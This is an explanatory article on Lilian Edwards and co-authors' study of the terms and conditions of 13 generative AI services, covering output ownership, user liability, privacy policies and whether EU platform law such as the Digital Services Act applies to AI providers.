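# Lilian Edwards on Generative AI, Model Terms and Conditions, and Copyright

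## Why did Lilian Edwards study the terms and conditions of AI models?

Lilian Edwards is a Scottish scholar of internet law. In early 2023 she and four co-authors read the terms and conditions of 13 generative AI services, which produce text, images, audio or video from a user's prompt. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only the previous November. Most countries had no law specific to such products, but the companies offering them had already written rules for their users. *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues, 2024) found that these rules mostly gave users ownership of the output and left them with the legal risk.

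Edwards has taught internet law since 1996 and worked on law and artificial intelligence since 1985, according to Newcastle University's *Staff Profile*. Edinburgh Law School's *Book Launch*, a notice for the new edition of a textbook she co-edits, lists her as Emerita Professor at Newcastle and a visiting scholar at Edinburgh. She is also an Honorary Professor at CREATe, the University of Glasgow's copyright research centre. Her AI study combines two interests she had before generative AI. She had written for years about when internet companies should be held responsible for what their users post, including a 2010 report on copyright for the World Intellectual Property Organization, and she had also written about privacy policies and standard contract terms.

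### Private ordering and its instruments

Lawyers use the term private ordering for rules that private parties, rather than the state, set for others through contracts, licences and policies. Of the kinds AI companies use, Edwards and her co-authors place the terms and conditions that a user accepts at the more binding end, along with copyright licences and privacy policies. At the less binding end are acceptable use policies, which list what users may not do with a service, and codes of conduct and statements of principle, which are better for public relations than for enforcement.

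The boundary is blurry in practice. The image service Midjourney threatened in its terms to ban users who broke its community guidelines, so guidelines that looked like advice on manners carried a sanction.

Edwards and her co-authors needed a broad definition of terms and conditions, so they adapted one from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online intermediaries. It covers any clause that governs the contract between a provider and its users, whatever the clause's name or form. They added licences and privacy policies, though they acknowledged that these may not strictly be contract terms in law. A privacy policy still affects how people use a service, and it can inform people who never signed up.

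A company that builds an application on someone else's model often has to pass the model provider's conditions on to its own customers, who may never have dealt with the provider.

### Why the terms matter

Edwards studied the terms mainly because they apply from the day a user opens an account, while legislation takes much longer. The EU's AI Act passed in the spring of 2024, but its Article 50, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect, took effect only in August 2026. In the United States in early 2024, the only mandatory federal measure on large models was an executive order that affected only public agencies. China moved fastest, but its interim rules on generative AI came into force on 15 August 2023, after Edwards and her co-authors had finished their first round of reading. Copyright owners had sued several AI companies by then, but the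 cases were far from decided.

When CREATe announced the study in *New Working Paper ‘Private Ordering and Generative AI’* (2024), it warned that terms "may be all we have for some time". Some governments are still reluctant to legislate. In September 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked about a law against superintelligence and declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reports in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*.

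Edwards and her co-authors went further and called private ordering "probably the most significant current form of governance of foundation models", meaning the large general-purpose models on which many services run. That was a fair judgement in 2024, but it is weaker now that some of the EU's duties apply. A statute still leaves a company plenty to decide, however. Edwards discussed an example in CREATe's *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026). To comply with Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the AI company Anthropic began to watermark text from its model Claude, including text that Claude had only helped a person to write. Some users objected that this went beyond the law. Edwards replied that the Act neither requires nor forbids a mark where the AI merely assists with standard editing, which left the decision to Anthropic.

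Edwards and her co-authors would prefer democratically made law to private ordering for controlling the risks of generative AI. They open with the writer Cory Doctorow's remark that the real choice is between regulation by governments and regulation by corporations. They also studied the terms because a company's own documents can reveal that it is breaking consumer or data protection law. Regulators and campaigners have long read platform terms to find such breaches.

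### The older complaint about online terms

Scholars had criticised online terms for decades before chatbots had them. Their basic complaint is that almost nobody reads them. Privacy policies are extremely long, and research going back to 2004 found that understanding them takes university-level reading skills. Companies also revise them often without asking for fresh consent, so even a diligent reader's knowledge would soon be out of date. Under contract law, this makes little difference. *TL;DR* (Samples, Ireland and Kraczon, 2024) studied 195 contracts from smartphone-based social platforms and observed that consumers are routinely bound by contracts they have not read and often could not have read.

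Reading the terms would not help much, because a user cannot negotiate them. The only alternative is to use another service, which is hard on social media because people stay where their friends are and a few firms own the networks.

The legal scholar Przemysław Pałka called the conditions of online platforms "terms of injustice" and argued that society should stop tolerating them. He argued that a firm with a near-monopoly is under no pressure to pass on to customers what it saves through one-sided small print. For such firms, he rejected the common defence that small print lowers costs and competition passes the savings on. He also objected on democratic grounds that platforms govern their users much as a state would, but users cannot vote them out.

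Edwards and colleagues are sympathetic but call this a "nuclear option" that is unlikely to happen. They put more faith in laws that curb the worst clauses. Edwards and Abel (2014) had reached a similar position in a report on consumer trust in cloud services, where they compared two ways of improving privacy terms. One was to summarise a policy in simple icons, like the laundry symbols on clothes. There was some evidence that icons help people understand, but purely voluntary schemes had failed because neither companies nor consumers had enough reason to join. The other, standard contract clauses, had a better record. Companies used them widely when they sent personal data out of the EU, because mandatory law had pushed them to.

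It is unclear how much of the old complaint applies to AI. People skip a chatbot's terms for the same reasons they skip a social network's, and they have no more power to change them. But the argument about lock-in is weaker, because people can switch chatbots without losing touch with friends. Edwards and her co-authors left the question of whether competition would produce fairer terms to future work, though they thought it more likely that a "de facto cartel" would keep imposing the clauses that suit a few large companies.

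### How the study worked

Researchers already had good collections of platform terms. ToSBack tracked changes in terms of service, a Princeton project had gathered about a million privacy policies, and the Platform Governance Archive had stored the policies of major social media companies since 2021. In January 2023, as far as Edwards and her co-authors could tell, nobody was systematically collecting terms for generative AI. The Open Terms Archive began a collection in October 2023 with four providers. A team led by Natali Helberger analysed terms from the same early period, but covered only five providers and concentrated on journalism.

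With money from UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, Edwards assembled a small team. Igor Szpotakowski was then a doctoral candidate at Newcastle, and Gabriele Cifrodelli and Joséphine Sangaré were doctoral candidates at CREATe. James Stewart, of the University of Edinburgh, was the one member from outside law; his field is science and technology studies. They worked from January to March 2023 and settled on 13 services:

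- **Text:** ChatGPT; Google's Bard, since renamed Gemini; ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu; CLOVA Studio, from the South Korean company Naver; AI Writer, from a company called Simplified; and the translation service DeepL.
- **Images:** Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, NightCafe and Lensa, which the authors describe as a Russian service.
- **Audio or video:** Gen-2, from the company Runway; Synthesia; and Colossyan.

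The team chose these products to include small companies as well as large ones, and countries beyond the United States, the UK and the EU. They also wanted a mix of closed products such as ChatGPT and more open ones such as Stable Diffusion, whose model anyone could download under a public licence. The variety turned out to matter little, because much the same clauses came up everywhere.

For each service they read the terms, any privacy policy, and sometimes further documents such as community guidelines. On copyright, they asked who owns the output, who is responsible if it infringes someone's copyright, and whether the provider has any procedure to prevent or deal with infringement. They also looked at data protection, harmful content and the handling of disputes, but published little on disputes because those clauses hardly differed from the ones in ordinary American consumer contracts.

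They did all of this by hand, and have said they would use automated tools next time, which can check more contracts. *AI in search of unfairness* (2022) presents a system from a project called CLAUDETTE that detects unfair terms in consumer contracts. The system focuses on limits on liability, one-sided changes, one-sided termination, removal of content, and arbitration, but not on ownership of a model's output. Reading by hand was a sensible choice for a first look at a new kind of contract, when nobody yet knew which clauses would matter.

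The team reviewed the privacy policies again at the end of 2023 because they had found so little about data protection the first time and wanted to see whether anything had changed. In the meantime, the Italian data protection authority had taken action against ChatGPT. The team did not repeat the copyright part of the study.

The study exists in three versions. CREATe published the working paper in May 2024. A journal article, *Private ordering, generative AI and the platformisation paradigm*, followed in January 2025 in *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*. Its title refers to its argument that AI companies present themselves as neutral platforms. *Private Ordering and Generative AI* appeared online in August 2025 as a chapter in a Cambridge handbook. All three rest on the same reading of terms and conditions from early 2023, so they count as one piece of evidence.

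### Limits of the study

The authors acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses. They describe their results as qualitative and say the design was too ambitious for the three months they had. They use the phrase "representative sample" in their abstract, but 13 services picked for their variety cannot represent a market in the statistical sense. A count such as nine out of 13 describes only these services. The working paper also does not set out a coding scheme or any check of one reader's judgement against another's, which matters when a clause is ambiguous.

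The study also covers only terms offered to the general public. The team tried to include companies that build products on other firms' models, and looked mainly at legal services. They could not get the terms of Harvey, a much-discussed AI product for law firms, because the company treated them as a trade secret. For others, such as the "robot lawyer" DoNotPay, they could not establish whether the product used a large model. They dropped this part of the plan, although the abstract still mentions "some downstream deployers". Business customers may well get better terms than consumers, but the study provides no evidence either way.

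The terms kept changing while the team was reading them, so the team published a snapshot as of the end of March 2023, a "line in the sand" of historical value. Yet the footnotes that cite the terms give 4 December 2023 as the date of last access. This matters little for ChatGPT and Lensa, because the links to their terms point to versions dated March 2023 and December 2022 respectively. Most of the other links lead to pages that the companies could have rewritten between March and December. The team may have just rechecked the links before publication, but a reader who wants to confirm what Midjourney's terms contained in March 2023 would have to find an archived copy.

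For Stable Diffusion, the footnote links to Dezgo, a third-party website, not to Stability AI, the company behind the model. The licence is a standard text distributed with the model, so its wording should be the same in both places. However, it does not include the terms that Stability AI set for people who used its own online services.

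## What do the terms say about ownership, liability and personal data?

Edwards and her colleagues read the terms of 13 services. Eleven gave users ownership of the output, and ten made users liable if an output infringed someone's copyright. Both exceptions on ownership are doubtful. Baidu's terms for ERNIE Bot claimed all intellectual property in its platform, including "content", so the study's table of copyright clauses lists the provider as owner, but the researchers thought the clause probably covered only Baidu's infrastructure. They marked AI Writer as "unclear" in the table, but elsewhere they counted it among the services that gave users ownership.

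Under the terms of four of the 11 services (Lensa, Midjourney, Synthesia and Gen-2), the user owned the output but gave the provider an extensive licence to use it. Lensa's licence was "perpetual, revocable, nonexclusive, royalty-free, worldwide" and allowed the company to adapt users' pictures and license them to others.

The table has no liability entry for Bard, CLOVA Studio or DeepL, so it doesn't fully support the statement by Edwards and her co-authors that the user was liable "in every model studied". The wording in their key findings, "in almost every case", is closer. Midjourney was the bluntest, warning users who knowingly infringed and cost the company money that "we're going to come find you and collect that money from you". Lensa, in more conventional language, made users responsible for content that "may infringe, misappropriate or violate" other people's rights.

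Two other clauses could cost users more. The terms for Stable Diffusion offered the model "as is", without promising it was free of infringement, and capped what the provider could owe a user at $100. (The study took these terms from Dezgo, so the cap may not be Stability AI's own.) OpenAI required ChatGPT's users to indemnify it, which means covering its losses if their use of the service made it liable to someone else. No provider admitted in its terms that its own training of the model might result in infringement.

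Eight services had a clear procedure for preventing infringement or dealing with it. Midjourney blocked certain words in prompts and encouraged users to report infringing images to moderators. NightCafe could delete content, suspend accounts and pass some prohibited material to the authorities. Several companies let copyright owners request removal. Lensa, which the study describes as Russian, did so under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, while ERNIE Bot referred to Chinese law. The study's claim that every provider moderated content is also too strong, because the table has "not really" for Stable Diffusion and Colossyan and "no" for Gen-2, CLOVA Studio and DeepL. Midjourney told its users "We are not a democracy," and the other companies that moderated content also kept the final decision.

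### What owning an output means

A company can assign copyright in an output only if that copyright exists, and often there may be none. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) explains that the US Copyright Office considers most AI output to be in the public domain. In the Office's view, copyright arises only where a human conceived and executed the traditional elements of authorship, so someone who types a short prompt and keeps the first picture probably gets no US copyright in it. Newman and Sawicki, both law professors, think it unclear whether the Office's position will last. Many companies that expressly assign outputs have allowed for the uncertainty with phrases such as "to the extent we acquire any rights".

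UK law is more generous. Since 1988 it has protected computer-generated works that have no human author. It treats the person who made the "arrangements necessary" for the work as its author, and for generative AI that will usually be whoever wrote the prompt, according to *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, by the law firm RPC. However, the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposed changing the law to remove this protection, for lack of evidence that it is useful, while continuing to protect works that people make with AI's help.

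So the same clause could give a user in London a copyright that a user in New York would not get. Where no copyright exists, "ownership" mostly means that the provider will not claim the output for itself. The user can use the picture but cannot rely on copyright law to stop others from copying it.

### An example: who pays for a copied character?

Suppose a parent asks an image service for a friendly dragon for a birthday invitation and posts the result online. The dragon is a near copy of one from a film, and the studio objects. Assume the service's terms combine several of the clauses above: the user owns the output, the provider gives no warranty against infringement and caps its liability at $100, and the user must indemnify the provider.

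The ownership clause gives the parent no defence against the studio, because the provider could pass on only the rights it had in the picture, and it never had the studio's rights in the dragon.

The studio never agreed to the terms, so the terms cannot stop it from suing the parent, the provider or both. Copyright law is unsettled on which of them would be liable. US courts have held a shop directly liable when it makes copies for customers, but not when it lets customers use its photocopier. Generative AI does not fit either case well, because neither the parent nor the provider chose to copy the film's dragon.

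If the studio sues the parent and wins, the parent could try to recover the money from the provider. But the provider disclaimed any promise that its pictures would be free of infringement. Even if some claim survived that disclaimer, the parent would get at most $100.

If the studio sues the provider instead, the provider can use the indemnity to make the parent pay. According to Newman and Sawicki, US copyright law allows damages of up to $30,000 per work even for innocent infringement. The $100 cap would not protect the parent, because it limits only what the provider owes the parent. The parent could therefore owe $30,000, and perhaps the provider's legal fees. Midjourney's threat was narrower. It was aimed at people who "knowingly infringe", so it would not have applied to a parent who had never heard of the film.

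Newman and Sawicki accept that most providers would probably not do this to their own customers, because it would be terrible publicity. But they point out that the record industry sued individual file-sharers in the 2000s. They also say an AI company could go bankrupt after losing copyright cases. The trustee in charge of its remaining assets would not need to keep customers happy, and might even have a duty to collect from them.

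The parent's best hope against the provider is consumer law. Edwards and colleagues thought these combinations of disclaimers, caps and indemnities might be wholly or partly invalid in consumer contracts in many countries, though a user would need the money to challenge them. In the EU, the Unfair Contract Terms Directive treats a term as unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. In *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues applied this test to the terms of six AI services.

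The disclaimer and the $100 cap look most vulnerable, because the directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes clauses limiting a consumer's rights when the supplier performs badly. The indemnity could fail the general test, because it makes the user pay for results that depend heavily on the provider's model. Pandit and colleagues make a similar argument about liability for outputs, pointing out that users can change their prompts but cannot control the model or the hidden instructions that companies add to those prompts. The clause giving the parent ownership would probably survive, since it favours the consumer.

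Even if a court struck out every clause that hurts the parent, the studio could still sue the parent directly. These rules also would not protect someone who sold the invitations as a business. Users in the United States can expect less protection, because courts there generally enforce warranty disclaimers and caps on damages.

### Personal data

Providers had given much less attention to personal data than to copyright. Nine of the 13 services had privacy policies that referred to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which also covers companies elsewhere that sell to people in Europe. Edwards and colleagues write that seven policies referred to California's privacy act, but their table shows only three (Google's, Lensa's and Midjourney's), and they do not explain the difference.

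In early 2023, 11 of the 13 services gave clear contact details, but none told users much about their data rights other than access and erasure. The policies mostly dealt with registration details and prompts. They did not cover the personal data that companies had gathered from the public internet to train their models, even though this data gathering affects people who have never used the services. OpenAI did not give a legal basis for processing personal data, which the GDPR requires, and told people to email if they wanted something erased.

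At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on ChatGPT. Straight afterwards, OpenAI added a legal basis and a form for erasure requests. By the end of the year, 12 of the 13 services had updated their policies, and all 12 described more of users' rights than before. Nine services still offered only an email address for complaints, and two did not offer even that. Given the timing, Italy's order very likely caused OpenAI's changes. It may also have prompted the other services' updates, but the study cannot rule out that these would have happened anyway.

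By late 2025, the companies were much more open about using people's conversations for training. Pandit and colleagues found that five of the six services they studied stated in their terms that they would train on users' inputs and outputs unless the user opted out. Google was the exception only because it dealt with training in a privacy policy that was not part of its terms. Anthropic's terms allowed it to train on a conversation even after an opt-out if the user had rated one of the answers.

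### Do the findings hold up?

Two larger or more systematic studies have since examined many of the same issues. Newman and Sawicki combined a venture capital firm's list of the 50 most visited generative AI websites with a law firm's list of products that its clients wanted to track, then removed duplicates and unsuitable products, leaving 86. Their assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025, and at least two assistants read each set. Pandit and colleagues studied six well-known services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek) and archived their terms as of 6 November 2025. Two people separately answered 59 questions about each service, and a colleague with experience of legal terms helped them resolve differences between their answers.

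| Study | Terms from | Services | User owns the output | Risk on the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and colleagues | Early 2023 | 13 | 11 | User liable for infringement: 10 |
| Newman and Sawicki | Early 2025 | 86 | 57, plus 4 where it depends on payment | User must indemnify provider: 75 |
| Pandit and colleagues | November 2025 | 6 | 6 | User liable for outputs: 6 |

The finding on liability is well supported, although the three studies measured slightly different things. Pandit and colleagues also fill one of the gaps in the 2023 table, reporting that Google's terms for Gemini (formerly Bard) made users liable for its output, as did the terms for ChatGPT and Claude. Several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, revised their documents after November 2025, but a preliminary check found that several of the main problems remained.

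User ownership is less common than the 2023 study suggested. In Newman and Sawicki's sample, 21 products had no clause on whether the user owned anything, which leaves the question to ordinary copyright law. A few companies gave paying customers more rights. The image service Leonardo, for example, let paying users own their pictures but claimed ownership of those made by free users.

Newman and Sawicki also found licences back to the provider more often, in 54 of 86 products compared with four of 13 in the earlier study. These figures cannot show whether the clause has spread, because the two teams chose different products and may have read borderline clauses differently. Of the 54 licences, 26 either let the provider use outputs for any business purpose or set no limit.

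Newman and Sawicki also closely examined the material that users put in, which the 2023 study had barely covered. This may matter more to artists and writers than the ownership of outputs, since copyright normally already protects their own photographs or songs. The terms of 73 products gave the provider a licence over such material, and 38 of those licences were irrevocable. In Newman and Sawicki's example, a photographer uploads a portrait to Midjourney for editing, and the terms allow Midjourney to put the original on its home page or sell copies of it. Editing an uploaded picture does require some permission to copy it, but not permission to sell it.

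The biggest change since early 2023 is that some providers now promise to protect certain customers from copyright claims. In November 2023, OpenAI announced its "Copyright Shield", which would cover the legal costs of customers accused of infringement. The offer applied only to enterprise customers and developers who build on its models, not to ordinary ChatGPT users. Newman and Sawicki found such a promise in the terms of only two of the 86 products they studied, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot. They left out several products whose makers rely heavily on private contracts with businesses, so probably far more business customers are protected than this suggests. For consumers, the position is largely as Edwards and her co-authors described it.

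### Which terms could a provider enforce?

The terms also contain long lists of things that users must not do, which vary far more between companies than the clauses on ownership and liability. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025, sorted into 15 categories. Anthropic had rules in all 15 and xAI in only seven. The only categories in which all five companies had rules were illegal activity, violence and hatred, child safety, and abuse of the platform. Davidson and colleagues conclude that companies are shifting accountability onto users, but the studies in the table above are better evidence for that because this paper mainly compares prohibited uses.

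Many of these restrictions may be hard to enforce in court. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that model outputs are largely not copyrightable, and neither are model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A copyright licence permits something that would otherwise infringe, so without copyright there may be nothing to license.

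A provider could sue for breach of contract instead, but some US courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows. Five of the six services that Pandit and colleagues studied banned users from training models on outputs, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a user posts a chatbot's answers online, a rival company that never accepted the chatbot's terms can collect them and train on them.

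When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no model provider had sued for damages or an injunction over these restrictions. Companies had only suspended some accounts, although violations were common. For example, almost all licences for open image models such as Stable Diffusion prohibited sexual images of people who had not consented, but people made them anyway. Legislators have still relied on such terms. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers that license their systems to contractually require licensees to preserve the systems' ability to label AI-generated content.

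These doubts matter less for the indemnity in the dragon example. A promise to cover someone's losses does not depend on anyone owning copyright in the output, so the provider could try to enforce it even if the picture were in the public domain.

Other parts of the terms also make it harder for a user to challenge such a clause. Newman and Sawicki found arbitration clauses, which send many disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, in 47 of their 86 products, and bans on class actions in 44. These provisions are less common here than in online terms generally, and 28 of the arbitration clauses made an exception for intellectual property disputes. But 83 sets of terms allowed one side alone to change them, so even a clause that favours users, such as ownership of outputs, may not last. Newman and Sawicki want lawmakers to void the most one-sided clauses and consider penalties for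 companies that keep using them, because even an unenforceable clause can deter people from making a claim.

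## Are AI providers platforms, and should platform law apply to them?

Edwards and colleagues see a "platformisation paradigm" in AI providers' terms and conditions, in which providers present themselves as neutral intermediaries, like social networks or search engines, even though their own models generate the content. No provider's terms set this out as a strategy. Edwards and colleagues infer it from how the clauses fit together.

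The ownership clauses present a generated picture as the user's own content, and the liability clauses make the user responsible for it. Many providers also accept takedown notices from copyright owners and threaten to ban users who keep infringing. Video-sharing sites treat uploaded films in much the same way, and in return the law protects them from liability. Edwards and her co-authors argue that AI providers act as if this protection covered them too.

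### Where safe harbours came from

This protection is called a safe harbour. The United States created one for copyright in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, and the EU followed in 2000 with the E-Commerce Directive, which also covered other unlawful material. Under both laws, a company that stores material for its users is generally not liable for what they upload, as long as it removes unlawful material once it knows about it. The American law also requires the company to have a policy of banning repeat infringers, so a clause that bans them looks like an attempt to qualify for the safe harbour.

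Lawmakers had practical reasons for the bargain. Liability for everything that millions of users posted could have put hosting companies out of business, but the people harmed, notably copyright owners, still needed a remedy. There was also a moral argument that it was wrong to hold a host liable for content nobody had told it about. Edwards and her co-authors think this argument had lost much of its force within a few years. In Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo trace the special treatment to a lack of editorial control, because a host, unlike a publisher, does not decide what its users write.

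The Digital Services Act (DSA) kept the EU's liability exemptions and added duties towards users. If AI providers were treated as platforms only when it suited them, they could claim the exemptions while avoiding the duties.

### Do the terms show a strategy?

Edwards and her co-authors consider two simpler explanations. One is that company lawyers routinely deny all responsibility and wait for someone to sue. That would explain the liability clauses, but not why companies gave up ownership of outputs they might have sold.

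The other explanation is that companies gave up rights to the outputs in return for users' prompts and uploads, which they could use to train better models. Edwards and her co-authors find this less convincing now that providers seem to accept that users can probably opt out. But the explanation could still hold, because a company can collect a great deal of data from people who never change a setting.

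The study also found that small providers around the world seemed to have copied their terms from social media companies, so a start-up with a takedown clause may have had no view on its own legal status. Some services also had an ordinary reason for such a clause. NightCafe's terms, for example, let moderators flag users' "creations and comments", so it was running a community as well as an image generator.

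The terms are therefore good evidence that providers acted like platforms, but weak evidence of why they did. Whether the law treats them as platforms doesn't depend on their motives.

### Is a model a host?

The DSA's exemption for hosts covers information "provided by a recipient of the service", meaning a user. When someone asks an image service for a dragon, the user provides only a short prompt, and the model generates the image. Edwards and her co-authors conclude that foundation models do not in themselves fall under the DSA.

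They rely partly on Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), who wrote in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* that users request information through prompts but "can hardly be said to provide this information". Hacker and colleagues also cited a 2011 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company can lose its status as a host if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting material its users posted. A company whose model writes the material is much more involved than one that promotes its users' material.

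This argument is strong for outputs but weaker for other parts of the service. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) agree that a provider does not host its model's outputs, but argue that it does host prompts, because users supply them and expect to find their old conversations later. They make the same argument about custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users build with their own instructions and files. The creator can publish one for any registered user to find, much as a developer publishes an app. Edwards and her co-authors had already conceded that OpenAI's store for these products "muddies the waters somewhat".

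Even so, hosting prompts would not protect a provider from claims about outputs. In the birthday invitation example, the parent's request for a friendly dragon was lawful, and the studio's complaint is about the picture the model produced.

### Chatbots as search engines

A chatbot could still fall under the DSA as an online search engine. In *Is it a Platform?*, a study of how EU liability rules apply to large language models, Botero Arcila (2023) agreed that their providers host AI-generated content, not users' content, but argued that a chatbot might qualify as a search engine. The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format", which includes a written answer. A recital to the EU's AI Act supports her reading. It describes a chatbot that searches websites and combines the results into one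 answer as a way of providing a search engine.

Edwards and her co-authors called the idea "ingenious" but objected that people rarely use image or code generators as search engines, and that many models have too few users to count as very large search engines. The first objection limits Botero Arcila's argument but does not show that she was wrong about chatbots. The second is weaker, because the user threshold only determines whether the DSA's extra duties apply. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), both OpenAI and the European Commission had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024.

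On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service with that status. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web". The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the threshold as 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function alone. The study by Edwards and her co-authors mistakenly gives the threshold as 45 million annual users.

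OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. It must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to minors, elections and fundamental rights, among other things. It must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its global revenue.

It is less clear whether these duties cover ordinary conversation. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) writes that the DSA should now apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to include the chat function in its risk assessment anyway, as a system "related" to search.

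Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT works as a search engine even when it is offline, because its answers draw on what it learned from the web in training. That stretches the definition too far, since a model that answers from its training does not search any websites.

Other AI services are in different positions:

- **AI answers in Google Search and Bing** come under the DSA because the Commission has designated both search engines.
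- **Grok**, the chatbot built into the social network X, already faces an investigation under the DSA, as The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports. But Bassini and Palumbo warn that the Commission may have power only over X, and not over Grok itself.
- **Standalone image generators** that do not search the web still have no obvious place in the DSA.

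In the Commission's view, then, Botero Arcila was right about ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot. Edwards and her co-authors' view that generative AI was unlikely to fit the DSA at all now looks too broad. Their main legal claim, that a model's output is not hosted content, is unaffected because the Commission did not classify ChatGPT as a platform. The Commission's decision may still be tested in court, as Amazon and Zalando have done with their own designations. No court had applied the definition of a search engine to generative AI by February 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026).

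### What the DSA's duties would give users

Edwards and her co-authors want the EU to amend the DSA to cover foundation models. They found AI companies' moderation opaque and arbitrary, with few chances to contest a decision, and the DSA already addresses those problems on social media.

Three of its articles matter most. Article 14 requires a company to have clear terms that explain how it moderates content, and to consider users' fundamental rights when it enforces those terms. Article 15 requires public reports on moderation. Article 17 requires a company to give users its reasons when it removes their material or suspends their accounts.

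The study gets these duties slightly wrong. It presents Articles 14 and 15 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) as rules for hosting services and places the duty to give reasons in Article 15. Articles 14 and 15 apply to intermediary services generally, and the duty to give reasons for individual decisions is in Article 17, which applies only to hosts.

Whether AI providers count as hosts affects the proposal, because Article 17 covers only hosts. Suppose an image service bans an artist because its filter wrongly flagged a harmless prompt. Under terms like Midjourney's in 2023, the company could do this without explanation. Article 17 would make it explain which rule it believed the artist had broken and on what facts, so the artist would at least know what to dispute. But Edwards and her co-authors argue that AI providers are not hosts, and classifying a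 chatbot as a search engine would bring in Articles 14 and 15 but not 17. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right that providers host prompts, a company that bans someone over a prompt may already owe an explanation. Otherwise the EU would have to extend Article 17 expressly.

The DSA would do much less about the clauses that put the legal risk on users. Edwards and her co-authors suggest that they may conflict with the respect for free expression that Article 14 requires. This is a stretch, because that duty covers how a company enforces its rules against users, not who has to pay under an indemnity when a third party sues. Under the DSA, the parent with the copied dragon could get a clearer explanation of the indemnity but still have to pay.

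Bassini and Palumbo make a better argument for extending the DSA. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to a general-purpose model before anyone builds a product with it. They can require a developer to test how the model responds to prompts about suicide, but they do not directly cover the chat window, where a company might show a warning, stop the conversation or contact the emergency services. The DSA's risk assessments could cover the whole product.

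Those assessments are expensive. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, who supported ChatGPT's designation in *Searching for Answers*, cite estimates of $150 million to €260 million for a large platform. But an amendment could keep the costly duties for the largest services and apply only the basic ones to small AI companies.

### Would providers get the safe harbour too?

Bringing AI providers into the DSA could also give them the immunity that Edwards and her co-authors say they do not deserve. Bassini and Palumbo would accept this as part of a "stick-and-carrot" deal, in which AI providers take on the DSA's duties and receive its protection from liability. They argue that it would be harsh to hold a company strictly liable for everything a "black box" produces. They also think lighter liability would help small companies and European competitiveness.

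Edwards and her co-authors reject the comparison of AI providers to hosts. In their view, a provider is not the "hapless victim" of what its users do, because it supplies the system that creates the content. It may be unable to predict a particular answer, but the provider, not the user, chose the training data and the filters.

Notice and takedown also suits generative AI badly. A host can delete a film from its website, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time for one person. By the time somebody complains, there may be nothing public to delete, and the next user may get the same false statement. The provider could add a filter or retrain the model, but those remedies are less certain than removing a file.

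Immunity for providers could also leave users worse off. If the film studio had to send the image service a notice before suing it, the studio would have more reason to sue the parent instead. The law would then shift legal risk to users, which is what Edwards and her co-authors criticise the terms for doing.

The EU could impose the DSA's duties on AI providers without giving them its immunity from liability, because the DSA sets out the two in separate chapters and exempts hosts only for content that users provide. That limit also means that calling ChatGPT a platform would not automatically have protected OpenAI from claims about its answers. Stan is right, though, that the label would have strengthened the case for treating those answers as other people's content.

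ChatGPT's current status is close to this arrangement. OpenAI has duties as a search engine provider, but the DSA does not make clear which exemption, if any, a search engine gets. Lorente and Gardhouse note that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to give search engines the protection for temporary copies, but the final law left this out.

The proposal by Edwards and her co-authors would be stronger if it explicitly separated platform duties from the safe harbour. An amendment could apply Articles 14, 15 and 17 to AI providers and state that generated output does not count as information provided by the user. Without such a provision, companies would have a new argument for claiming the safe harbour.

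### Other remedies

Edwards and her co-authors also discuss China, where companies must get the regulator's approval before they offer a generative AI service to the public. The documents they submit include their terms. The regulator had registered 117 models by April 2024. The authors suggest that a government could use such a process to standardise terms and keep out abusive clauses, as a drug regulator checks a medicine before it goes on sale.

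Having a regulator approve the terms would spare users from having to sue, but the paper gives no example of the Chinese regulator making a company remove an unfair clause. The Chinese terms in the study cannot show whether approval works, because the team read them before the rules took effect. Companies also change their terms often, so the regulator would have to review the revisions. And a regulator that approves a list of forbidden prompts gains power over what people may say, which is a serious drawback in a country with weak protection for free speech.

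Unfair contract terms law can apply to the caps and indemnities that the DSA does not cover, and it needs no new institution. Edwards and her co-authors see it as a likely starting point outside the EU. But somebody has to bring a case, and few people would do so over a chatbot subscription. A regulator or consumer organisation that challenged a standard clause could help far more people at once.

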